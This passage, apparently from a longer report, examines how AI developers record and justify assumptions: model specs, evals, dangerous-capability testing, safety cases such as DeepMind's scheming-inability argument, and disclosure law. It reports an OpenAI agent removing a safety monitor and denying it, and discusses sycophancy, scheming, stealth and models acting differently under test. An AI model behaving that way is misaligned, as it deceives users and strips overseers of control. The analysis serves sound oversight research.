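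OpenAI said afterwards that it would treat problems such as deception, unreliability and personality as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence was qualitative and the user trials looked good. It also promised to add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, and announce even subtle updates with an explanation of their known limitations. Blocking launches on qualitative evidence will cause some unnecessary delays, but the company apparently now prefers these to releasing another bad update.

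OpenAI also planned an optional early trial for users who want to give feedback. This could help, but it assumes that these volunteers resemble the people most at risk, who may be using the chatbot for comfort late at night. OpenAI conceded that it had not focused on how many people had begun to ask ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which was less common a year earlier. In Dewar's terms, this growth was a signpost that an assumption about the product was failing. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company's earlier explanation, describes a related mistake. OpenAI had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. Testing for such changes would require following users for weeks.

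### Documents that give reasons

Several kinds of document are meant to make such choices visible. In 2022, Thomas Krendl Gilbert and colleagues proposed Reward Reports for systems that developers keep updating after release. In a Reward Report, designers record what the system optimises and why, how it might fail, and which measures they will watch without optimising them, and they keep a log of changes. The paper's main example is a report on BlenderBot 3, a chatbot from Meta. For the GPT-4o update, such a report would have included an entry for the thumbs-up signal and, ideally, a separate measure of sycophancy. The designers would have had to think of sycophancy themselves, which they had already done.

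Large developers have instead published long descriptions of how their models should behave. OpenAI released the first version of its Model Spec in 2024. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the spec as a target usually zero to three months ahead of its models' actual behaviour. The spec centres on a "chain of command", which ranks instructions from OpenAI, from the developers who build products on its models, and from users. Nobody outside OpenAI can override the hard rules, such as the one against helping to make a bomb, but developers and users can change the defaults. In one example, a user wants a business plan for a tobacco company, and the model should write it without asking the user to justify the business ethically.

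OpenAI gives reasons for many of these choices. For example, it doesn't want its models to pursue the benefit of humanity on their own initiative, although that is the company's stated mission. Its reason is that if models obeyed only the instructions OpenAI considered good for society, the company would be deciding moral questions for a huge number of people. A critic could reply that the hard rules and the defaults also contain moral judgements, so OpenAI can't avoid this role entirely. Because OpenAI has stated its reason, critics at least have a specific claim to dispute.

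The current version of OpenAI's Model Spec dates from October 2026. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that more capable models need to understand people's intentions and values in situations their instructions don't address. OpenAI therefore organised the new version around five values, which Constantin (2026) lists in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* as being faithful to what people intend, limiting harm, being honest and transparent, supporting people's own choices, and acting with care. OpenAI considers faithfulness the foundation, and wants the model to grasp what people want instead of following their words literally.

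This assumes that people have an intention for the model to grasp. If Ghafouri and colleagues are right, people sometimes form a preference only when they have to choose. The new Spec partly allows for this. In passages quoted in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026), OpenAI tells the model to consider what a user might want after more thought, such as not sending an angry email. But the model should help the user reflect, and shouldn't treat its own prediction as a decision the user has already made.

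Mowshowitz compared the old and new versions. OpenAI had removed instructions for the model to love humanity and be curious, and described this as deleting guidance on style. Mowshowitz objects that loving humanity isn't a matter of style. OpenAI's description depends on an assumption about what those instructions did, and he could challenge it only because both versions were public. OpenAI has asked the public where they disagree with the new balance, but Longino's standard for useful criticism also requires the company to change something when the critics are right.

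Anthropic relies more on explanation. *Claude's new constitution* (Anthropic, 2026) describes the constitution for the company's Claude models as a document that sets out Anthropic's intentions and the reasons for them, and that directly shapes the models in training. The constitution warns, for instance, against teaching Claude to recommend professional help whenever someone mentions their feelings, even when this wouldn't help the person. Claude might learn from such a rule that it is the kind of entity that cares more about protecting itself than about the person it is talking to. This is an explicit assumption about how training on a narrow rule affects a model's behaviour elsewhere, and researchers can test it.

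The reasons in the constitution therefore have two audiences, outside critics and Claude, which learns from them. Critics would usually want to know the reasons that Anthropic's staff acted on, and these aren't necessarily the reasons that train Claude well.

### Testing the documents

A developer that has published how it intends its models to behave can check whether they comply. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes OpenAI's test, which has 596 prompts covering 225 important clauses of the Model Spec as it stood in March 2026. In one prompt, a developer has told the model to reply with a single haiku no matter what, and a user asks for three to choose from. The model passes if it writes only one, because developers' instructions take priority over users'.

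GPT-4o complied with the Spec on 72 per cent of the prompts, GPT-5 Thinking on 89 per cent and GPT-5.4 Thinking on 87 per cent. The rise from GPT-4o is large, although part of it may come from testing an old model against newer rules. The change from GPT-5 Thinking to GPT-5.4 Thinking could easily be chance, since its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about −6 to +2 percentage points if we treat the results as independent.

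The grader was GPT-5 Thinking, which also got the highest score. Guo and Wolfe had people check the prompts and the scoring instructions, but a model may still overlook the kinds of mistakes it makes itself, or interpret an ambiguous clause the same way when grading as when answering. A second grader from another company would help test this. Guo and Wolfe also acknowledge that the prompts are simple, everyday requests, with fewer than three per clause on average. The scores are therefore weak evidence about difficult cases, where the document's wording matters most.

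Mowshowitz makes a similar complaint about the examples in the October version. He thinks many have obvious answers, so they don't teach a model or a reader what to do when two values conflict. Honesty and kindness, for example, can conflict when a friend asks about a bad haircut.

In 2025, Jifan Zhang and colleagues looked for such conflicts systematically in *Stress-testing model specs reveals character differences among language models*. They generated more than 300,000 requests, each designed to force a choice between two legitimate values. For example, a request for advice on charging different prices in rich and poor regions sets business success against fairness. They gave the requests to 12 leading models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI and measured how strongly each answer favoured each value. The models disagreed significantly in more than 70,000 cases.

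Models from different companies follow different documents, so disagreement between them isn't necessarily a fault. Comparing five OpenAI models is more informative, since OpenAI wants them all to follow the same Spec. When the 12 models disagreed strongly, all five were at least five times as likely to violate the Spec as when the 12 largely agreed. The researchers traced some of these cases to conflicting principles, such as assuming users have good intentions and refusing potentially dangerous requests. In others, the text allowed more than one reasonable interpretation. The requests were deliberately difficult, so the results don't show how often users run into such problems, but they do identify passages to fix.

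Spizzirri (2026) argues in *The Specification Trap* that correcting passages will never be enough if the document then stays the same. One reason is that the meaning of a value can change as AI becomes more capable. For example, a developer might tell a model to be transparent, meaning that it should explain its reasoning clearly. Once models can write clear and convincing explanations that don't match how they reached an answer, it becomes ambiguous whether "transparent" means clear or faithful. Another reason is that values such as liberty and equality may have no common measure, in which case no fixed weighting of them can be correct.

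Spizzirri's objection is a good argument against treating any specification as final, but it doesn't apply to the Model Spec, which OpenAI revises regularly. However, each released model learned from the version that existed at the time, and revising the text doesn't change a model already in use. Revision also works only if somebody notices that a word has acquired a second meaning.

### Whether trained behaviour carries over

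Even a perfect document wouldn't guarantee good behaviour. OpenAI gives four reasons why its models depart from the Spec. Training may lag behind the text, may accidentally teach something that contradicts it, and can't cover every situation. A model may also give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons, then behave differently in new situations. This last problem is the hardest to detect because the model behaves as it should in training. According to Constantin, OpenAI disclosed in October 2026, a week before the new Spec appeared, that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so.

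Developers have to assume that behaviour learned in training carries over to new situations, since nobody can train a model on every request it will receive. Kutasov and colleagues (May 2026) tested this assumption at Anthropic in *Teaching Claude Why*, using older Claude models. They trained a model to advise people facing ethical dilemmas, then tested how it behaved when it faced fictional dilemmas itself. Its rate of misbehaviour in this test fell to about zero, although giving advice is quite different from acting. Training on documents about Claude's constitution, and on stories in which AI systems behave well, also helped.

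The researchers also trained the model directly on cases similar to those in the test. This improved its test score but made no difference in separate audits of its behaviour. If Anthropic had looked only at the test, it could have concluded that this training worked too. A developer therefore needs to check whether good behaviour carries over to situations that differ from both the training cases and the usual test. The results support Anthropic's decision to explain its reasons to Claude, though they come from the company itself and newer models may respond differently.

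Jack Lindsey is less optimistic in the *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026). Lindsey's team at Anthropic, which studies what happens inside models, wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The statement summarises the team's experience and doesn't measure how often these failures happen. The team has some reason to emphasise the limits of training, because they make its own research more valuable. But a company has little to gain from exaggerating its own models' failures, so the admission deserves some weight.

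The two accounts are compatible, since some kinds of training can carry over well to new situations even if most don't. Developers can't tell which kind they have used from the wording of a constitution or from good behaviour in ordinary conversations. A company that has trained a model to be honest in chats still has to check whether it reports test results honestly when it works alone on a long programming task.

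## The assumptions behind a claim that a system is safe

A model that behaves well in ordinary use may still be able to do serious damage, for example by helping someone make a biological weapon. Developers therefore test their strongest models for dangerous abilities. Many of their safety plans have relied on the inference that a model is safe to release if it does not show these abilities in testing.

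Failing a test rules out an ability only if every model with that ability would pass. A model that can't write a ten-line program can't write a ten-thousand-line one either, but a model that fails a written chemistry quiz might still be a useful assistant to a chemist.

If tests do not flag a model as dangerous, how much that should reassure the developer depends on the share of dangerous models the tests would catch. Suppose the developer thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that a model is dangerous, and the tests never flag a harmless one. If the tests would catch 90 per cent of dangerous models and do not flag this one, the chance that it is dangerous drops to about 2 per cent. If they would catch only half, the chance is still 11 per cent. The share is hard to measure because nobody has a large collection of dangerous models to try the tests on.

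### Ten assumptions behind the tests

Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, list ten assumptions that developers make when they argue from such tests. They start with the usual procedure for an existing model. Evaluators consider how the model could cause harm, design proxy tasks that stand in for the dangerous ones, and try to get the model to do them. If it succeeds, the developer holds it back or deals with the risk first. If it fails, the developer treats it as safe, which relies on three assumptions:

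| Assumption | Can developers justify it for misuse by people? | Can they justify it for systems that act autonomously? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Complete threat modelling: evaluators have considered every way the model could cause harm | Perhaps, if they can find every route that malicious people could find | This may be much harder, because a model may notice routes that people miss |
| Valid proxy tasks: a model that fails the proxy task would also fail the dangerous one | Perhaps, if they understand the threat as well as the attackers do | It is unclear how |
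| Adequate elicitation: evaluators have brought out the model's full abilities | Perhaps, if they have better access to the model than the public has | It is unclear how |

To assess the risk of misuse, evaluators only have to get as much out of a model as malicious users could. Testing a version without safety training gives them an advantage if the public can use only a monitored version on the developer's servers. For autonomous systems, evaluators have no human users to compare themselves with, so they have to get close to the limit of what the model can do. Models also sometimes behave differently when they recognise a test, so a poor result is weaker evidence of inability than it appears.

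The evaluators' advantage disappears if the developer publishes the model's weights, the numbers that training produced. Anyone can then modify the model as the evaluators did and keep trying for years. So Barnett and Thiergart's cautious optimism about misuse applies mainly to models that stay on the developer's servers.

Developers also use tests to judge whether the next model, which they haven't trained yet, will be dangerous. They look for precursor abilities, which they expect to appear before the dangerous ones, and plan to stop when they find them. Barnett and Thiergart identify seven assumptions here:

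| Assumption about future models | Barnett and Thiergart's assessment |
| --- | --- |
| Evaluators have considered every way the next models could cause harm | Perhaps justifiable for misuse one day, but not yet; not feasible for autonomous systems |
| The proxy tasks measure the precursor abilities | As difficult as for existing models |
| The dangerous ability can't appear without the precursor | Nobody can rigorously justify this at present |
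| Evaluators have fully brought out the precursor abilities | As difficult as for existing models |
| The dangerous ability needs enough extra computing power for a test to catch the precursor first | Nobody can predict the size of this gap, or whether it exists |
| Evaluators track everything that improves models, including data and algorithms | Perhaps feasible, if developers have to report honestly |
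| Evaluators can forecast abilities accurately | No track record exists yet |

The assumption about computing power can fail even when the precursor comes first. Suppose a developer tests a model each time the computing power it has used doubles. If the precursor appears at 100 units and the dangerous ability at 150, tests at 90 and 180 units will miss the warning. Testing more often would help, but only if the precursor appears at a lower level of computing power than the dangerous ability.

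The more assumptions a safety claim depends on, the less likely it also is that all of them hold. If evaluators are 90 per cent confident in each of the three assumptions about an existing model, and the assumptions are independent, they should be only 73 per cent confident that all three hold. For the seven assumptions about future models, the figure is 48 per cent. If any assumption is false, the tests no longer support the claim that the model is safe, though the model may still be safe.

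### Stopping when the justification fails

Barnett and Thiergart want any regulation that relies on these tests to make developers publish and justify each of their assumptions. Developers could withhold details that might give malicious people new ideas. Outside experts would review the justifications. Development would stop if the tests showed a high enough chance of danger, if the developer did not list its assumptions, or if the reviewers found the justifications inadequate. For high-risk systems, the reviewers would have to judge that the assumptions hold with "very high probability".

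One objection is that no developer could meet this standard. Barnett and Thiergart themselves think that nobody currently knows how to justify several of the assumptions for autonomous systems. The rule would therefore stop work on any system that might be dangerous by itself, whatever its test results, and developers would seem to have little reason to run the tests.

Barnett and Thiergart reply that developers should probably run the tests even when they can't justify the assumptions, because the results are still informative. They are right, because the assumptions matter much more when a model fails at a dangerous task than when it succeeds. If a model performs the task in a test, it can do that task, even if the evaluators overlooked others. If the assumptions are unjustified, the only thing a developer can't do is treat a model's failure as evidence of safety.

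The reply explains why the tests are worth running, but the rule could still amount to a ban. That depends partly on whether developers can support a claim of safety in another way, such as by limiting what a system can reach, and partly on where the threshold for "very high" is set. On Rudner's reasoning, the threshold should depend on how bad each mistake would be, so people who think a halt would do great harm will want a lower one. Barnett and Thiergart give no number, so their proposal also contains an unstated value judgement.

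A rule that penalises weak justifications also gives developers a reason to omit their weakest assumptions. Reviewers could guard against this by starting from the ten assumptions listed by Barnett and Thiergart, who say their list is not exhaustive. A regulator could also require publication and review without the automatic stop, and respond to a weak justification by restricting where the developer may use the system. Critics would still get the developer's list, but developers would have less reason to take it seriously.

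### What a safety case adds to a list

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given setting. Unlike a list of assumptions, it shows which conclusion each assumption supports. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the formal introduction of safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965. They have since spread to fields such as cars, health care and high-rise buildings. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) recommends that governments encourage AI companies to write and share safety cases and support outside organisations that can review them.

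One common format consists of claims, arguments and evidence. The author starts with a top claim, such as "this drone can fly safely in current wind conditions", and divides it into narrower claims. The author then gives an argument for why the narrower claims together establish the one above, attaches evidence, such as test results, to the lowest claims, and explains why it supports them. Each narrower claim is thus a target for the reasons below it and a reason for the claim above it, as in Hitchcock's account of complex arguments.

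Critics then look for defeaters, which are specific reasons why a claim, a piece of evidence or a step between them may fail. For the drone, one defeater is that it may meet unexpected turbulence higher up. The author can respond by limiting the claim to low flights, adding evidence about turbulence, or accepting the remaining risk and explaining why.

Safety cases are particularly good at exposing assumptions in the steps of an argument. In ordinary prose, a developer can write that a drone did well in a wind tunnel and is therefore safe in wind, without stating the assumption that the tunnel resembles real weather. In a safety case, the developer has to explain that step, so a missing or weak explanation is easier to notice.

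### DeepMind's argument about scheming

In 2025, Google DeepMind published a safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro about scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes how six people reviewed it, each working about one day a week for three months.

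DeepMind argued that a misaligned model, meaning one with the wrong goals, would need two abilities to cause severe harm. One is stealth at the level of the most skilled humans. The other is basic situational awareness, which includes knowing facts about its own situation and being able to use them. DeepMind then argued from tests that the model lacked at least one of these abilities. If H is severe harm, S is stealth and A is situational awareness, the argument is:

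H → (S and A)

not S, or not A

therefore, not H

This argument is logically valid and seems to have a safety margin. If DeepMind were wrong about the model's stealth, the conclusion would still follow from its lack of situational awareness, and vice versa.

The reviewers deny that severe harm requires both abilities. A model without situational awareness might not need it if its users supply the relevant information, and a model without stealth might not need that if the people in charge approve of what it is doing. The reviewers therefore recommend that DeepMind argue that the model lacks both. The two positions differ when a model has only one of the abilities:

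| Does the model have stealth? | Does it have situational awareness? | Does DeepMind's argument rule out severe harm? | Does the reviewers' version? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Yes | No | Yes | No |
| No | Yes | Yes | No |
| No | No | Yes | Yes |

How confident a developer can be in a safety claim depends heavily on whether the model must lack two capabilities or only one of them. Suppose tests make DeepMind 90 per cent sure that its model lacks stealth and 90 per cent sure that it lacks situational awareness, and any mistakes in the two results are independent. If lacking either one is enough to support the claim, DeepMind can be 99 per cent sure of it. If the model must lack both, DeepMind can be only 81 per cent sure. If a single flaw in the testing would make both results wrong together, the figure is 90 per cent in either case.

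The dispute is about DeepMind's first premise, because the argument's logic is sound. If severe harm does require both abilities, the reviewers are asking DeepMind to show more than it needs to. But the support for that premise was weak. DeepMind cited two sources for an expert consensus that situational awareness is necessary. The reviewers found that the sources supported the claim that deliberate scheming requires some awareness, but did not establish how much. They also found that one of the sources discussed failures that require none.

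DeepMind's argument about stealth relied on the premise that people under ordinary oversight can't cause severe harm. Its diagram cited "threat modelling and examples" as evidence, but the reviewers found only a short paragraph comparing AI systems with employees. They offer two counterexamples, neither of which involved stealth. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, and in 2012 a software error cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million in 45 minutes.

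Both examples were accidents, so they are weaker objections to an argument about scheming than they look. The Knight Capital loss is also below the reviewers' own financial threshold for severe harm, which is $1 billion. But the examples do count against DeepMind's top claim as it is literally worded.

The claim was that the model "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned". The text below it was about harm through scheming in internal use, and the paper's abstract said only that the model was "almost certainly incapable". A misaligned model could also cause harm without scheming, for instance by openly pursuing a goal it had learned wrongly. Even the last row of the table is too optimistic about this kind of harm, because a model may need neither ability to cause it.

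The reviewers understood the broad wording to be deliberate. DeepMind apparently assumed that human oversight would prevent severe harm whether or not the model was scheming, so the whole case depends on that assumption. The reviewers recommend that DeepMind either narrow the claim or add arguments for the other kinds of harm. Narrowing the claim would be easy and would make the case more convincing, but someone else would then have to address the other kinds of harm.

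The tests supported the conclusion less strongly than their number suggested. Nine of the 11 tests of situational awareness were variations on one task, so the reviewers counted about three distinct tests. If each failure doubled the odds that a model lacks an ability, 11 independent failures would multiply the odds by 2,048, but three would multiply them by only eight. The reviewers gave no such numbers for the real tests because they thought any estimates would be too subjective. They judged the results to be moderate evidence that the model lacked these abilities on DeepMind's tasks, and only weak evidence that it lacked them in real use.

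DeepMind deserves credit for making much of this criticism possible, since it had already noted 10 of the 20 defeaters on the reviewers' list. But it did not estimate the risks those 10 posed or explain why the risks were acceptable.

The review has limits. Robin Bloomfield, one of the reviewers, helped develop the method they used, so the team is not neutral about whether safety cases should follow it. The reviewers couldn't tell whether DeepMind had used the safety case to decide on a release or regarded it as research, and they judged it by the stricter standard for a release. DeepMind meant the argument to cover only the model's immediate successors over about four months. Developers want models to understand their situation because this makes the models more useful, so a claim that a model lacks situational awareness is likely to go out of date quickly.

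### Recording the critic's assumptions

A defeater also relies on assumptions. In *Defeater Cards*, Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026) propose a form for recording these assumptions along with the defeater. They reviewed 46 papers, mostly about safety cases, and derived 16 criteria for good documentation. The card records what the defeater challenges, why it matters, who raised it, when and where it applies, and how the developers will deal with it. Its "underlying assumptions" field lists the premises that the analyst used to interpret the evidence and judge whether the defeater was plausible.

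For example, one safety case covered a drone that flies beyond its operator's sight and must detect other objects in the air using radar, a camera and signals from other aircraft. The safety case assumed that several sensors would make detection more reliable. But in glare or radar clutter the sensors can disagree, and the drone then alternates between avoiding an object and ignoring it. In two of eight test flights, it reacted too late to meet its safety requirement.

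The analysts listed as their own assumption that sensor noise follows the same statistical pattern in every environment. This is odd because the defeater is about sensors that become less reliable in particular conditions. The analysts may have entered an assumption from the original safety case in the field meant for their own. Readers can see the problem and ask about it because the card records the assumption as well as the defeater.

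A card for the reviewers' objection to DeepMind could be useful in the same way. The reviewers would have to write down their assumption that people are reasonably likely to supply whatever the model lacks. DeepMind could then argue that this is unlikely in a particular setting.

The evidence for the cards is preliminary, since Gohar and colleagues demonstrate them with their own examples and leave user studies to future work. They found that several published defeaters amounted to "Unless it doesn't work", which the cards' specific questions should discourage. They also warn of "defeater hacking", in which a team records many minor doubts and leaves out the serious ones so that its safety case looks robust. The cards can't prevent this, because the team chooses which ones to write.

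### Safety on paper

Researchers often justify safety cases for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems, by pointing to their use in industries such as nuclear power and aviation. But that record is relevant only if AI developers also adopt those industries' methods. Feakins and colleagues, who work on safety engineering and law at the University of York, think that they mostly haven't.

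The main difference is that engineers in established industries begin a safety case early in development and update it until the system goes out of service, while AI researchers have mostly written about safety cases for release, when the developer argues from tests of a finished model. Feakins and colleagues contrast this with aircraft engines, which are safe because of decisions engineers made throughout development, with tests as only one part of the evidence. They also found a published example that linked evidence directly to a claim without an argument explaining why the evidence was relevant. The DeepMind reviewers found the same fault in the case they examined.

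Tests alone are not enough, as a rough calculation shows. The DeepMind reviewers note that safety engineers typically want the probability of a catastrophic failure to be around one in a billion. If a system completes n independent trials without failure, we can be 95 per cent confident that its failure rate is below about 3/n. Demonstrating a rate below one in a billion would therefore take about three billion trials without failure, all representative of real use.

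It is less clear that the older methods would close this gap. An engineer designs each part of an aircraft engine for a purpose and can explain the choice. As Barnett and Thiergart point out, developers don't build specific abilities into a model this way, and often learn what it can do only by testing it. Records of how a developer chose its training data and methods would still help, but they can't provide the same kind of assurance as an engine's design.

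The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt has argued that safety cases have bad "epistemic effects" and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case does collect evidence about risks throughout development. They blame the problem on "paper safety", in which a developer writes the safety case to confirm a decision it has already made. Their reply works if the developer starts early and is willing to change course. But anyone whose job is to argue that a system is safe will be tempted to look for favourable evidence, however early they start, so someone else should be assigned to argue that it is unsafe.

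### Safety cases at OpenAI

OpenAI has adopted a version of this idea. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which it published on 28 September 2026, says that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. The company called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that they would be hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of ability brings new complexity. The guidelines apply during training, so they partly meet the criticism that AI safety cases begin too late.

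Bu Shuqing describes the procedure in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* (2026), a report for the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn. Once a training team has written its case, a member of another team looks for weaknesses in it, writes a dissenting report, and assesses the risk separately. The training team has to respond. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and each can veto the training run. If someone later finds a problem that could invalidate the case, such as a new security flaw, the company is supposed to start a plan for pausing all affected runs.

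The dissenting report is a good idea because it makes someone responsible for finding defeaters. But its author still works for the company and may share assumptions with the training team that an outsider would question. It is also unclear how often a senior leader would veto an expensive run because of a colleague's doubts.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, describes safeguards for three stages. During research, the company contains models in sandboxes, which are closed-off computing environments. When its staff use a model, the company tests the model's alignment and closely monitors its behaviour. After public release, it protects against misuse as well as misalignment. Each safeguard would need its own branch in a safety case, because each can fail for different reasons. Monitoring, for example, helps only if somebody responds to its warnings. The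 September guidelines partly cover this. Bu reports that they require training to pause automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert within a set period. That rule relies on the assumption that the monitoring system raises an alert when it should.

Outsiders need access to the company's systems to check an assumption like that. According to Bu, the guidelines give auditors enough access to verify a safety case, and OpenAI promises to publish the findings of investigations into serious incidents. Barnett and Thiergart's proposal would also make the assumptions and their justifications public by default. A safety case that only auditors can read is still useful, but the public has to trust the auditors' judgement and independence.

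The outside reviewers of DeepMind's safety claims worked from published documents, apart from asking DeepMind to clarify its top claim and comment on a draft. They were free to criticise anything, but had to guess whether "internal deployment" meant deployment within DeepMind alone or to all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. They say the most similar work was done by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, when it reviewed Anthropic's reports on the risk of sabotage by Anthropic's models.

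OpenAI is now trying a closer arrangement with independent assessors. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November 2026, names METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce as assessors of OpenAI's model alignment, safeguards and monitoring systems. They work in a secure environment on the company's premises, under rules for settling disputes, disclosing conflicts of interest and publishing results. They may be able to check things that readers of a published safety case cannot, such as how often the monitoring system misses something. But they depend on OpenAI for access, so the rules on disputes and publication will matter most when their findings are unfavourable to the company.

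## What developers disclose and what the law requires

OpenAI gave METR and the other assessors access voluntarily. Most of developers' published datasheets, model cards and safety cases were voluntary too. EU and California law now requires some documentation, but companies still decide how much to tell the public about most of their choices.

### Scoring thirteen companies

The most systematic evidence of what developers disclose comes from an annual index of companies that build foundation models, the large models that other developers adapt for many uses. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether the company disclosed the size of its training data. Of these indicators, 34 cover the resources used to build the model, 30 cover the model itself, and 36 cover what happens after release.

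Seven companies wrote their own reports, and the researchers compiled the other six from public sources with help from an AI agent. Two researchers scored every indicator independently and agreed 89.4 per cent of the time. The companies could then reply, and by the end of this stage their scores had risen by almost ten points on average. A low score therefore partly reflects a company's failure to respond.

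The mean score was 40.69. IBM got 95, the highest in the Index's history, while xAI and Midjourney got 14. The averages for individual topics also varied widely:

| Topic | Example of what companies have to disclose | Average score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Properties of the training data | Its size and mix of languages | 15% |
| Usage data | How much people use the model | 25% |
| Computing power | The amount used in the final training run | 26% |
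| Impact | Which products and large customers use the model | 29% |
| Risks | Results of risk tests at release | 32% |
| Capabilities | Test results and how to reproduce them | 40% |
| Acceptable use policy | What users may and may not do | 69% |

Companies publish the rules that users have to follow, but say much less about what they did to build the model. Twelve of the 13 companies published results of capability tests, but only two published the code and prompts needed to repeat the tests. None adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the test questions, so readers can't check the scores for contamination.

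### How much of the fall is real

The mean score fell from 58 in 2024 to 41 a year later. Wan and colleagues conclude that transparency has deteriorated. They are probably right, but the drop in the mean exaggerates the decline because the companies scored and the indicators both changed.

Nine companies appear in both editions. IBM gained 31 points and Writer gained 16. Mistral lost 37, Meta 29 and OpenAI 14, and the other four lost fewer than ten each. On average, the nine lost about six points. The other 11 or so points of the drop in the overall average come from the change in companies. The four newcomers, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI, averaged about 22 points. The 2024 edition's top scorer, with 85, was not in the 2025 edition.

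Even the six points are hard to interpret, because only nine of the 100 indicators stayed the same. Another 55 were new, and the researchers adapted the other 36 from old ones. They made some of those 36 stricter. A company used to get a point for any clear description of several things its model could do, but now has to list the abilities it specifically trained the model for. They made others easier, for example by asking for the five largest data sources instead of all of them.

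Mistral's fall has other possible causes. It wrote its own report in 2024 but not in 2025. Companies that write their own reports tend to score about twice as high, partly because they include information that outsiders couldn't have found. The researchers also assessed an open-weight Mistral model in 2024 and a closed-weight one in 2025. The other eight companies lost only about two points on average.

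Some companies did become more secretive. In 2024, OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its source of computing power, and AI21 Labs gave the size of its training data as 1.2 trillion tokens. Neither company disclosed the same information in 2025. The scores also don't reflect smaller losses of detail. AI21 Labs once listed 768 processors of one type and 2,048 of another. It now says it used about 1,500 in all, with a rough split between the manufacturers, and it received the same score for this less precise answer.

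The latest edition, published in December 2025, can't show whether companies have disclosed more since the EU began enforcing its rules in August 2026.

### Facts and reasons

Nearly all the indicators cover factual information. Judging by their one-sentence definitions, only three of the 100 cover the purpose of a choice: the purpose of synthetic data (data generated by software), the purpose of each data-processing step, and the risk each safety measure is meant to address. About seven cover test results or the means to reproduce them. None covers the assumptions behind a choice or why the developer preferred it to an alternative.

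Developers can also state a purpose without revealing the important assumption. C4's developers could have earned the point for data processing by writing that their blocklist removed offensive pages, without mentioning that it also removed harmless ones.

Test results have a similar problem. In the disclosure that Wan and colleagues quote, IBM gave seven risk scores between 0.81 and 0.87, for categories such as deception and violence, and noted that a high score is good. Most companies published less than this, but a reader still can't tell whether 0.85 is good enough for a given use, or why this test is suitable. The scores are also labelled Granite 3.0, although the Index was assessing Granite 3.3. If the label is right, IBM was assuming that the older model's results still held.

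The Index weights every indicator equally, so a company gains as much by publishing its organisation chart as by measuring the overlap between training data and tests. A high score is only a proxy for whether an outsider could identify the assumptions that matter. Equal weighting is still a reasonable way to count disclosures, and critics need facts to find mistakes.

### What the EU asks developers to write down

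The law goes further than the Index in asking for reasons, though not always in public. These are the main documents that the EU and California require:

| Document | Who receives it | Does it have to give reasons? | Who checks it | Status in December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU technical file on a high-risk system | National authorities and approved assessment bodies | Yes, for key design choices | The same bodies | Not yet required |
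| EU technical file on a general-purpose model | Regulators, on request | Yes, for key design choices | The European Commission's AI Office | Required and enforceable |
| EU summary of training content | The public | Mostly not | The AI Office | Required and enforceable, but often thin or missing |
| California AB 2013 data summary | The public | Only briefly | No dedicated agency | In force, though xAI sued to stop it |
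| California SB 53 safety framework and reports | The public, with some reports going only to the state | For changes and redactions | The state's attorney general | In force |

High-risk systems under the EU's AI Act include software that screens job applicants. The European Commission's *Article 10*, a consolidated text from July 2026, says that developers' data practices for these systems must cover "the formulation of assumptions", in particular about what the data "are supposed to measure and represent". An assumption of this kind failed in the health-cost software, where medical costs were supposed to represent need.

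The European Commission's *Annex IV* lists what the developer must put in the technical file. The file must describe the key design choices, "including the rationale and assumptions made", and these include assumptions about the people the system is meant to be used on. It must also explain why the performance measures are appropriate and, where relevant, include datasheets on the training data.

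If these rules had applied to the health-cost software, its developers would have had to write that cost indicates need, that it does so for the patients concerned, and that accuracy in predicting costs is a good measure of success for a care programme. Having to justify these assumptions might have led them to the existing research on unequal spending.

But a less careful developer could have formally complied without finding the problem. Annex IV requires developers to report how accurate the system is for specific groups, and the software predicted costs about equally well for Black and White patients. Article 10 requires them to examine their data for biases that could lead to discrimination, but that examination would have revealed the problem only if somebody had compared costs with health. So the Act requires developers to declare and justify their assumptions, but it doesn't clearly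 require them to test each one.

These rules also do not apply yet. A package of amendments called the AI Omnibus postponed them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Under the European Commission's *Article 11*, smaller companies will be able to use a simplified form. Depending on how the Commission writes it, the form may leave out the questions about assumptions.

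The rules for general-purpose models, the Act's term for foundation models, are already in force. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex XI* lists what the technical file must contain. It includes the same phrase about rationale and assumptions, but leaves out the part about the people on whom the system will be used. The omission makes some sense because the developer of a general-purpose model can't know everyone it will affect, but it removes the requirement that would have been most useful in the health-cost case. Developers of the most powerful models must also describe how they test them and identify their limitations.

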